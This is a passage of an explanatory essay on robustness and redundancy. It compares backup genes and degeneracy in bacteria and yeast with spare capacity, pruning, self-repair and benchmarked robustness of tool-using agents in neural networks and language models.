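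Some deletions make a cell more stable. Bacterial genomes contain mobile elements, stretches of DNA that move or copy themselves and can disrupt the genes they land in. *Emergent properties of reduced-genome Escherichia coli* (2006) reports on strains with up to 15% of the genome removed, including these elements. These strains preserved added genes and plasmids (small rings of DNA) that were unstable in other strains.

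*E. coli* also produces error-prone enzymes for copying DNA when it is under stress. LeBlanc and Charles (2022) report in *Bacterial genome reductions* that removing these enzymes halved the spontaneous mutation rate. This helps manufacturers who want their bacteria to stay the same, but it could also give the bacteria fewer chances to adapt to a changing environment.

### Genes that matter only in some conditions

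Yeast offers a much broader test of whether seemingly unnecessary genes are useless. Biologists have collections of yeast strains, each lacking a different gene. Deleting any one of about 80% of the genes has no obvious effect on growth in rich medium. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues, in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, ran 1,144 assays that exposed these collections to various chemicals and environmental stresses. 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

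This strongly suggests that much apparent redundancy comes from testing in too few conditions. The 97% figure needs care, though, because with so many assays, some genes can appear to have an effect by chance. If each assay had a 1-in-1,000 chance of showing a false effect for a given gene, about 39% of genes with no real effect would show one in at least one of 500 assays. A measurable effect may also be small, and a gene that matters in one condition out of hundreds may do nothing in the next unforeseen one.

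If a gene matters only in some conditions, a species that never meets those conditions should tend to lose it. Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal (2011), in *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution*, looked for a related pattern in backup genes. They compared 308 free-living bacteria with 69 that depend on a host, most of which live inside its cells, where conditions are stable. The free-living bacteria averaged about 3,700 genes, and the host-dependent ones about 1,000.

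Mendonça and colleagues grouped each bacterium's genes into families with a common origin. Only one member was present in 22% of families in the free-living bacteria and 48% in the host-dependent ones. Losing genes leaves more families with a single member, so they simulated the shrinking of free-living genomes under six different rules, including one that removed genes at random and another that favoured families containing essential genes. None of the six brought the share of single-member families above 43%.

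The host-dependent bacteria had therefore kept more families, with fewer members in each, than these rules predict. Mendonça and colleagues conclude that a predictable environment weakens selection for robustness, so backups disappear. That is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They inferred selection because six simulations failed to match the data, and a pattern of loss they didn't simulate might fit. Part of the difference could also come from free-living bacteria gaining new copies.

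Many of these bacteria can't reproduce outside a host, which is an extreme lack of robustness to new conditions. But they have lost more than backups. LeBlanc and Charles give the example of *Buchnera*, a relative of *E. coli* that lives inside insects and has about a tenth as much DNA. Its host supplies many of the substances it requires, so it no longer needs the genes for making them. Even several perfect copies of every remaining gene wouldn't restore its ability to make those substances.

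### Copies and different parts

Copies of genes protect organisms against damage. Mendonça and colleagues summarise evidence that deleting a gene is often fatal if the genome has no related gene, but often does little harm if it has one. Deleting both members of a related pair is often harmful, which suggests that each can compensate for the loss of the other.

However, selection does not easily preserve exact copies. If a gene of 1,000 letters mutates at the rate of *M. mycoides*, and every mutation disables it, about one offspring in 32,000 loses the original copy and needs the spare. But mutations disable the spare about as often, and an individual that loses only its spare suffers no harm. Selection therefore gives the spare very little protection against decay.

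A different part that can do the same job is more likely to persist than a spare copy if it also has a job of its own. Selection keeps it for that job, so its ability to act as a backup doesn't have to be selected for separately. This is the main evolutionary argument for degeneracy. In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of living systems, from genes to populations. Andreas Wagner reviewed gene-deletion studies in 2005 and concluded that cooperation among different parts is at least as important as spare copies in making organisms robust to mutations.

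LeBlanc and Charles describe an example in *Mycoplasma* bacteria. The cell makes some vital substances through only one pathway, and the genes in that pathway are essential. When two separate pathways produce the same vital substance, neither appears essential in experiments that disable one gene at a time. Deleting both on the basis of those results would kill the cell.

Such hidden dependence is common in yeast. Geneticists who deleted yeast genes two at a time found about 550,000 pairs, roughly 3% of all possible pairs, whose joint loss did more harm than the separate losses would predict. Related copies of genes explain only part of yeast's tolerance of gene loss. Mendonça and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis which concluded that at most 28% of yeast's metabolic enzymes are dispensable because a related gene could take over. Other enzymes may be dispensable because a different chemical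 pathway makes the same product, or because they were not needed in the conditions considered.

Mendonça and colleagues also report that the more closely two related genes resemble each other, the more likely one is to compensate for the loss of the other. As genes diverge, they become less likely to share a weakness, but also less likely to be able to substitute for each other.

A backup's location also matters, because even identical copies can fail more independently if they are kept in different places. LeBlanc and Charles describe computer models of the metabolism of 55 bacterial species. Pairs of genes that cover for each other tended to lie far apart in the genome, so losing one long stretch of DNA was less likely to remove both.

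Most of this evidence concerns damage rather than new conditions. Two pathways that can replace each other after a mutation may still respond in the same way to heat, drought or a new poison. The yeast chemical assays are more relevant because they changed the conditions, but they removed single genes and did not compare the benefit of copies with that of different parts. The biological case that degeneracy gives robustness to new conditions therefore rests more on reasoning than on direct comparison.

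### Challenges without a precedent

Natural selection can't preserve a part for a challenge that has never occurred, because the part doesn't affect how many offspring its owner leaves until the challenge occurs. This is a serious objection to the idea that evolution builds up protection against unforeseen conditions.

Most of the evidence from cells is compatible with the objection. *E. coli* can make its own histidine because its ancestors often lived where there was none. The laboratory search used only rich broth, so minimal medium was a new condition for the search, but the species had met similar conditions before. In effect, evolution had already tested the full genome for much longer, and in more varied conditions, than the laboratory did. This is a good reason not to prune the genome on the basis of a few experiments, but it doesn't show that the deleted genes would help against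 something entirely new. Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance likewise predicts that a system is protected mainly against the kinds of trouble that shaped it.

Parts can persist after the conditions that favored them are gone, and how long they last depends on how much they reduce fitness. At the *M. mycoides* mutation rate, a 1,000-letter gene with no effect on fitness would have an even chance of remaining unchanged after about 22,000 generations. Flagella reduced fitness in a shaken flask, and most cells in a culture had lost the genes for them within roughly a hundred generations. A constant environment therefore first removes the protections that reduce fitness most, even if they would be the most valuable later.

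An old part can also turn out to have a new use. A pump that evolved to remove a plant toxin from a cell may happen to remove a modern drug. Selection preserved the pump because it removed the toxin, so its effect on the drug is luck. Having more kinds of parts makes such luck more likely, but it also increases the chance that one of them will react badly to the new substance.

The immune system deals with unfamiliar microbes more reliably. The body joins pieces of genes at random to produce an enormous variety of antibodies, some of which will fit microbes it hasn't met yet. When an antibody binds to a microbe, the cells that produce that antibody multiply. Antibodies are a standard example of degeneracy, since many different ones can bind to the same target and a single one can often bind to several targets.

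Selection could favour this mechanism without any ancestor having met this year's strain of influenza, because animals have regularly faced new microbes for hundreds of millions of years. Like the robot's store of gaits, the antibody repertoire covers only the kind of variation it contains, so it is little help against a sudden change in temperature. The animal also has to survive the several days that a first response can take.

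## Neural networks: spare capacity, pruning and self-repair

Neural networks usually have far more parameters than they need for a fixed test set, and engineers can often delete most of them with little effect on the test score. Researchers can test whether the deleted parameters would have helped in other conditions by comparing the network's performance in those conditions before and after the deletion. A mathematical argument also supports having more parameters than the data seem to require.

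### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit change in its input. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02. If the constant is very large, an attacker may be able to reverse the answer with a change too small for a person to notice.

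Suppose 60,000 points lie at random on a sphere in 784 dimensions, each labelled +1 or −1. (The numbers match MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, though real digits are not spread out like this.) One way to fit the labels is to centre a bump on each point, with a height equal to the point's label, that flattens to zero before it reaches any other point. Random points in so many dimensions are far apart, so the bumps can have gentle slopes. But specifying this function requires all 784 coordinates of every point, along with its label.

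You can save parameters by first projecting the points onto fewer dimensions. That brings them closer together, so the bumps must be steeper. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions roughly halves the distances and doubles the slopes:

| Dimensions kept | Numbers stored | Steepest slope, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 47 million | 1 |
| 196 | 12 million | 2 |
| 49 | 3 million | 4 |

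According to the theorem, no other design can do much better. If a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions closely enough, its Lipschitz constant is at least about √(nd/p), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting the data at all takes about n parameters, but keeping the slope moderate takes about nd. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly, and no parameter is enormous.
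- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with gentle slopes has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. This holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the inputs, and the function fits the training labels more closely than it could without memorising some of that noise.

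The proof resembles the count that gave the guarantee for short programs. In the simplest case, the labels are +1 or −1 at random and the function must match them all:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, it can't take the value +1 on many inputs and −1 on many others. At least one of the two values has a probability below about e^(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur often, so the probability that this function matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
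3. For a set of N such functions, the probability that any of them matches is at most N × e^(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd / ln N.
4. With p parameters, ln N is roughly proportional to p, so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

The limit on the size of the parameters matters because a single enormous number can store a lot of information. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law fails for three-layer networks without this limit. Peter (2026) reports in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that Shmalo, in a preprint from the same year, proves almost the same law for two-layer networks without the limit.

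### What the law leaves open

The law applies only to functions that memorise noise, so it counts against small solutions only when they must reproduce every label, including the mistaken ones. This resembles the photograph example, where demanding a perfect score ruled out the robust rule. A small rule that captures the pattern but gets the noisy labels wrong can be perfectly smooth, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early enough might avoid the need for a large network.

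Having nd parameters does not make a network smooth either. The law gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and a large network's constant can be far above it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) says the law predicts only the "potential" existence of a smooth fit. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network. In their setting, these models stay non-robust at any size, while another type becomes robust at about nd parameters.

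Smoothness is also a narrow kind of robustness. The function made of bumps tolerates small changes to its stored points, but it is essentially a table of answers. Its output is zero for any input far from all of those points, so it would be no use in new conditions.

Bubeck and Sellke make what they call a highly speculative comparison with real data. They guess that MNIST images have an effective dimension of only 15 to 150, so nd is between about 1 million and 10 million. In experiments that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, the accuracy under attack of networks trained to resist attacks rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that people had trained to resist attacks by then had at most about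 a billion.

These figures leave out the formula's constants. Peter proves a version that includes them. With those constants, the law guarantees that a network with one parameter per example has a Lipschitz constant above 1 only if the data have about a million dimensions or more, even in the most favourable case. Peter didn't try to optimise the constants, so the real threshold may be much lower, but engineers can't yet use the law to decide how large a particular network should be.

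### What deleted weights were doing

Pruning sets some of a network's weights (the parameters that connect its units) to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared their accuracy on each class of image with that of unpruned networks. The last column counts the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, out of the 1,000 in ImageNet:

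| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.46% | 119 |

The test had a 5% threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. The results for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning are close to that number. At 90% pruning the effect is clear, even though overall accuracy fell by only four points. Among the classes affected, the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

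Hooker and colleagues then looked at the images for which pruning changed the networks' most common answer. At 90% pruning, these were about 10% of the test images. They were already difficult for the unpruned networks, which got only 40% of a sample of them right. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected images needed a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Among photographs of celebrities, the affected images more often showed people with rare attributes.

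Some of what the pruned networks lost was of doubtful value, because a network that matches a wrong label hasn't necessarily learned anything useful. The participants judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others.

The deleted weights did help with distorted images, though. Networks with 90% of their weights pruned were 40% less accurate than unpruned networks on images with one type of random noise, but only 8% less accurate on images with changed brightness.

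Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how much of a network they could remove before its accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. They repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained the rest, then tested the result on ordinary and distorted images:

| Network | Removable, ordinary images | Removable, distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
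| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 needs 2% of its weights for ordinary images and about 19% for distorted ones, averaged over many kinds of distortion. With some kinds of noise, ResNet20 couldn't lose any weights without exceeding the limit.

This is close to a direct test of whether parts that look redundant on a fixed test set help in other conditions, and here many of them do. But removing them often did only modest harm. In ResNet20, pruning raised the error on distorted images by at most two or three percentage points more than it did on ordinary images.

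Training on varied distortions recovered much of the loss. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine kinds of distortion in training and retraining, they could again remove about 85% of ResNet20's weights, although some held-out distortions still caused problems. The held-out distortions also resembled the training ones, since both sets included noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected changes may occur after deployment.

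### Pruned networks that became more robust

The opposite result came from Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*. They pruned five image classifiers with six different methods, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested them on images with 15 kinds of distortion. The outcome depended on the type of method:

- Traditional methods either prune a trained network once and then train it a little more, or prune gradually during training. They reduced accuracy on distorted images, especially at high levels of pruning.
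- Rewinding methods train the network fully, prune it, and then repeat a full course of training before pruning again. Some of them also reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training. These methods moderately improved accuracy on both ordinary and distorted images.
- Initialisation methods never train the weights. They start from a large random network and use the training data to choose which weights to delete. They produced the largest gains on distorted images, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

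Diffenderfer and colleagues blame the earlier negative results on unsuitable pruning methods. That fits Hooker and colleagues' experiments, which used gradual pruning. But it doesn't fully explain the results of Liebenwein and colleagues, because they repeated the original training schedule after each round of pruning, which is essentially one of the rewinding methods that did well in Diffenderfer and colleagues' study.

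The results may differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Average accuracy over 15 distortions can rise even if accuracy on two or three of them falls. A test that allows a loss of only half a point on each distortion counts those falls but not the gains on the others. The networks also differed. Rewinding trains a network in full several times, so some of its benefit may come from the extra training.

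The initialisation methods make it less clear what "smaller" means. Suppose that a network starts with 10 million random weights and pruning keeps 500,000. A computer can regenerate the random weights from a short seed, but recording which ones to keep takes about 2.9 million bits. Storing trained 32-bit values for those 500,000 weights would take another 16 million bits. If the weights stay random, the choice of which to keep holds everything that the network has learned. In Kumar, Luo and Sellke's version of the law of robustness for pruned networks, which Peter describes, the count of effective parameters includes the information that the pattern of deletions carries about the data.

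The starting network also has to be large. With the initialisation methods, heavily pruned networks were more robust when they came from a larger original. So spare capacity was useful during the search, even though the finished network didn't need most of it. In the corridor example, by contrast, a tight limit on the search excluded controllers that would fail elsewhere.

Pruning also makes it practical to use several networks together, since six networks with 95% of their weights removed have only 30% as many weights in total as one full network. Diffenderfer and colleagues combined pruned networks that they had trained on differently altered images, and chose among them according to the kind of distortion in the test images. This is a form of degeneracy, much like the robot's store of gaits. The best combination reached a then-record 92.75% accuracy on distorted images from CIFAR-10, a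 set of small photographs.

All three pruning studies used image classifiers, and Hooker and colleagues left language models to later work. Applying the studies' percentages to language models would require new tests.

### When a language model loses a component

Retraining lets a pruned network adjust, but language models can also partly compensate for a missing component immediately, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this self-repair.

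Researchers measure self-repair in language models by comparing what a component directly adds to a prediction with the effect of disabling it. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score for every possible next word, so researchers can calculate how much a component directly adds to the score of the right word. They then disable the component by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on another text. If it had been adding 3 to the score and the score falls by only 1, the rest of the model has made up for the other 2.

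McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that disabling one attention layer, which moves information between words, caused another to compensate. They also found that some late layers of a different type normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked word.

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a text in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are parts of attention layers, do much of the copying of that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Disabling the three together with those eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate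 effects. Pairs of yeast genes that can substitute for each other show the same pattern.

Tests on the intact model hardly reveal the backup heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked all the other heads by the effect of disabling each one alone, a random backup head ranked above a random ordinary head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they disabled the three main heads first and ranked the others by how much the effect of disabling each one had increased, the figure rose to 94%. Disabling other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the response depends on which heads are missing.

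Compensation isn't always this complete. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four larger language models judge statements as true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the signal. Setting those neurons to the values they would have had for the opposite answer reduced the models' preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

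### Spare part or released brake

At least some self-repair in language models comes from a step called LayerNorm rather than from redundancy. LayerNorm divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. If removing a component shrinks that measure by 10%, the division makes everything that remains about 11% larger, even if no other component responds.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, checked this on the 2% of words where each component they studied had the largest direct effect. Replacing the component's output with zero always changed the scaling in the direction that amplifies the rest. Replacing it with an average did so 99% of the time, and replacing it with an output from another text did so 91% of the time. In one small model, they disabled a head in the last layer, where no later component could compensate, and still measured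 self-repair.

Rescaling can't explain everything, because Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. They suggest that most self-repair comes from what they call counterweights, which are components that already push against the main signal in the intact model. An invented example shows how this differs from a backup:

| | Main component | Other component | Total |
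|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, intact model | +10 | −4 | 6 |
| Counterweight, main component disabled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact model | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Backup, main component disabled | 0 | +8 | 8 |

In the first case, the total falls by 6 although the main component was contributing 10, so the standard measurement records 4 points of self-repair. But nothing has taken over the main component's job. The fall is smaller than 10 only because an effect that opposed the main component disappeared with it. In the second case, the model still does most of the work.

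To tell the two apart, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should do little until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. They expressed a component's contribution as

contribution = a + b × signal,

where the signal is +1 in the intact model, 0 when it no longer favours either answer, and −1 when it is fully reversed. A negative b means that the component opposes the main signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded clearly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines that the researchers had fitted to three signal strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate ones fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-copying heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

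This makes a sudden switch less likely but doesn't rule out real compensation. If a is positive, a component can oppose the main signal in the intact model and still support the right answer once that signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues' best examples changed from opposing the answer to supporting it when the signal became weak enough or reversed. Also, the components for the true-or-false task had weights that linked them to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights among them may not be typical.

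Gong and colleagues have good evidence that changes in the backup heads of GPT-2 small preserve its answer when the three main heads are disabled. When they disabled the main heads and held the backups at their original outputs, the model's margin for the right name fell sharply. Researchers still disagree about whether the backups are nearly idle before the main heads are disabled or already working against them.

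The best guess is that self-repair is mostly a side effect of features that training favours for other reasons. Ordinary training never disables a component, so it is unlikely to select for the ability to survive damage. Some networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random parts and so trains the rest to work without them, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout. Rescaling is a consequence of the model's arithmetic, and a counterweight may be useful for preventing overconfident predictions. Self-repair can still be useful as a side effect, just as a drug-removing pump is useful even though it evolved to remove a plant toxin.

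All of this concerns robustness to damage. None of these experiments tested whether backup heads help when an unusual text causes the main heads to make a mistake. A backup head that reads the same text may well make the same mistake.

### Larger networks under noise and under changed conditions

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict about whether size makes a network more robust. The first is from *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, in which Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from a chain of modules with 20, 40, 60 or 80 neurons each. The networks received a string of binary digits and had to compute properties of up to 40 of the most recent digits, such as whether the number of 1s was odd. When the researchers added random noise to the connections between modules, networks with larger modules kept more of their accuracy.

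The experiment's method of adding noise favours large modules, because each set of connections received the same total amount, whatever its size. A module of 80 neurons has 16 times as many connections to the next module as one of 20, so each connection received on average a quarter as much noise. Useless instructions protected evolved programs in the same way when each program received a single mutation. The experiment doesn't show whether large modules would still do better with the same noise on every connection. They might, because independent errors in many neurons partly cancel out.

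Hamidi and colleagues also trained a second version in which a small network generates the connections. This version needs far fewer trainable parameters but tolerated noise better when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons, so the shorter description went with more robustness. However, the researchers added the noise to the generated connections, not to the small network, where one error could affect many connections at once. They also added the same absolute amount of noise to both versions although the weights differed in scale, so the comparison may partly reflect weight size.

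The second result is about language models that use tools, such as a program for looking up the weather. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, gave 21 models 199 tasks and then repeated the tasks with 22 kinds of change. The changes fall into four groups:

- Observation changes reword the request or the tool descriptions, or add typing errors.
- Action changes add a decoy tool, often with the same name as the right one.
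- Reward changes make the information for choosing a tool misleading. For example, a tool's name may suggest that it is cheap when its description lists a higher cost.
- Transition changes make the first tool call fail, for instance with a time-out, so that the model has to try again.

For three families of models, Zhou and colleagues compared versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Subtracting the losses they report from each model's accuracy on the original tasks gives the last two columns:

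| Model | Original tasks | All changed tasks | Reward changes | Transition changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL, 8 billion | 67.8% | 47.9% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| MUA-RL, 32 billion | 68.3% | 52.7% | 28.6% | 46.5% |
| LoopTool, 8 billion | 71.4% | 47.6% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| LoopTool, 32 billion | 77.9% | 50.8% | 27.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 67.3% | 44.8% | 26.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 75.4% | 52.4% | 38.8% | 37.7% |

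Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models don't reliably lose less accuracy. After a failed call, LoopTool lost 30 points at the smaller size and 40 at the larger, and Qwen3 lost 29 and 38. Much of that increase arises because the larger models started with higher accuracy but scored about the same as the smaller ones on the changed tasks. Each loss is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the evidence that losses grow with size is weak. There is better evidence that quadrupling the size did little to help the models recover from errors.

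Size did help with other changes. Accuracy across all the changed tasks rose by 3 to 8 points in every family, and accuracy with decoy tools rose by 12 to 17. Only Qwen3 clearly improved on reward changes. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about much larger ones.

The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Hamidi and colleagues added random errors to a network that already behaved correctly, and spreading the work over more neurons reduces the effect of such errors. A misleading tool name pushes every part of a model towards the same wrong choice, so extra parameters with the same training don't average the error out, just as identical copies of a controller don't protect against a fault they all share. A model that gives up after a failed call needs a different behaviour, which extra parameters don't supply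 by themselves.

If that is right, different training should help where extra size did not. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained and published one version using ordinary examples, and Zhou and colleagues trained their version on examples with observation, action and reward changes. The two did equally well on the original tasks, but under reward changes the published version lost 45 points and their version lost 33. On all the changed tasks, their version scored 46.3%, compared with 40.4%, which is close to the score of a 14-billion-parameter MUA-RL model.

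The second version also recovered better from failed calls, although its training had not included any. Failures on those tasks fell from 808 to 702. After the varied training, the model gave up without making another call about 240 times, down from about 380. Wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462, because the model tried again more often.

Some robustness carried over to a kind of change that was absent from training, but training on that kind helped more. Zhou and colleagues trained another version on observation and action changes alone, and its accuracy under reward changes rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they included reward changes in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%.
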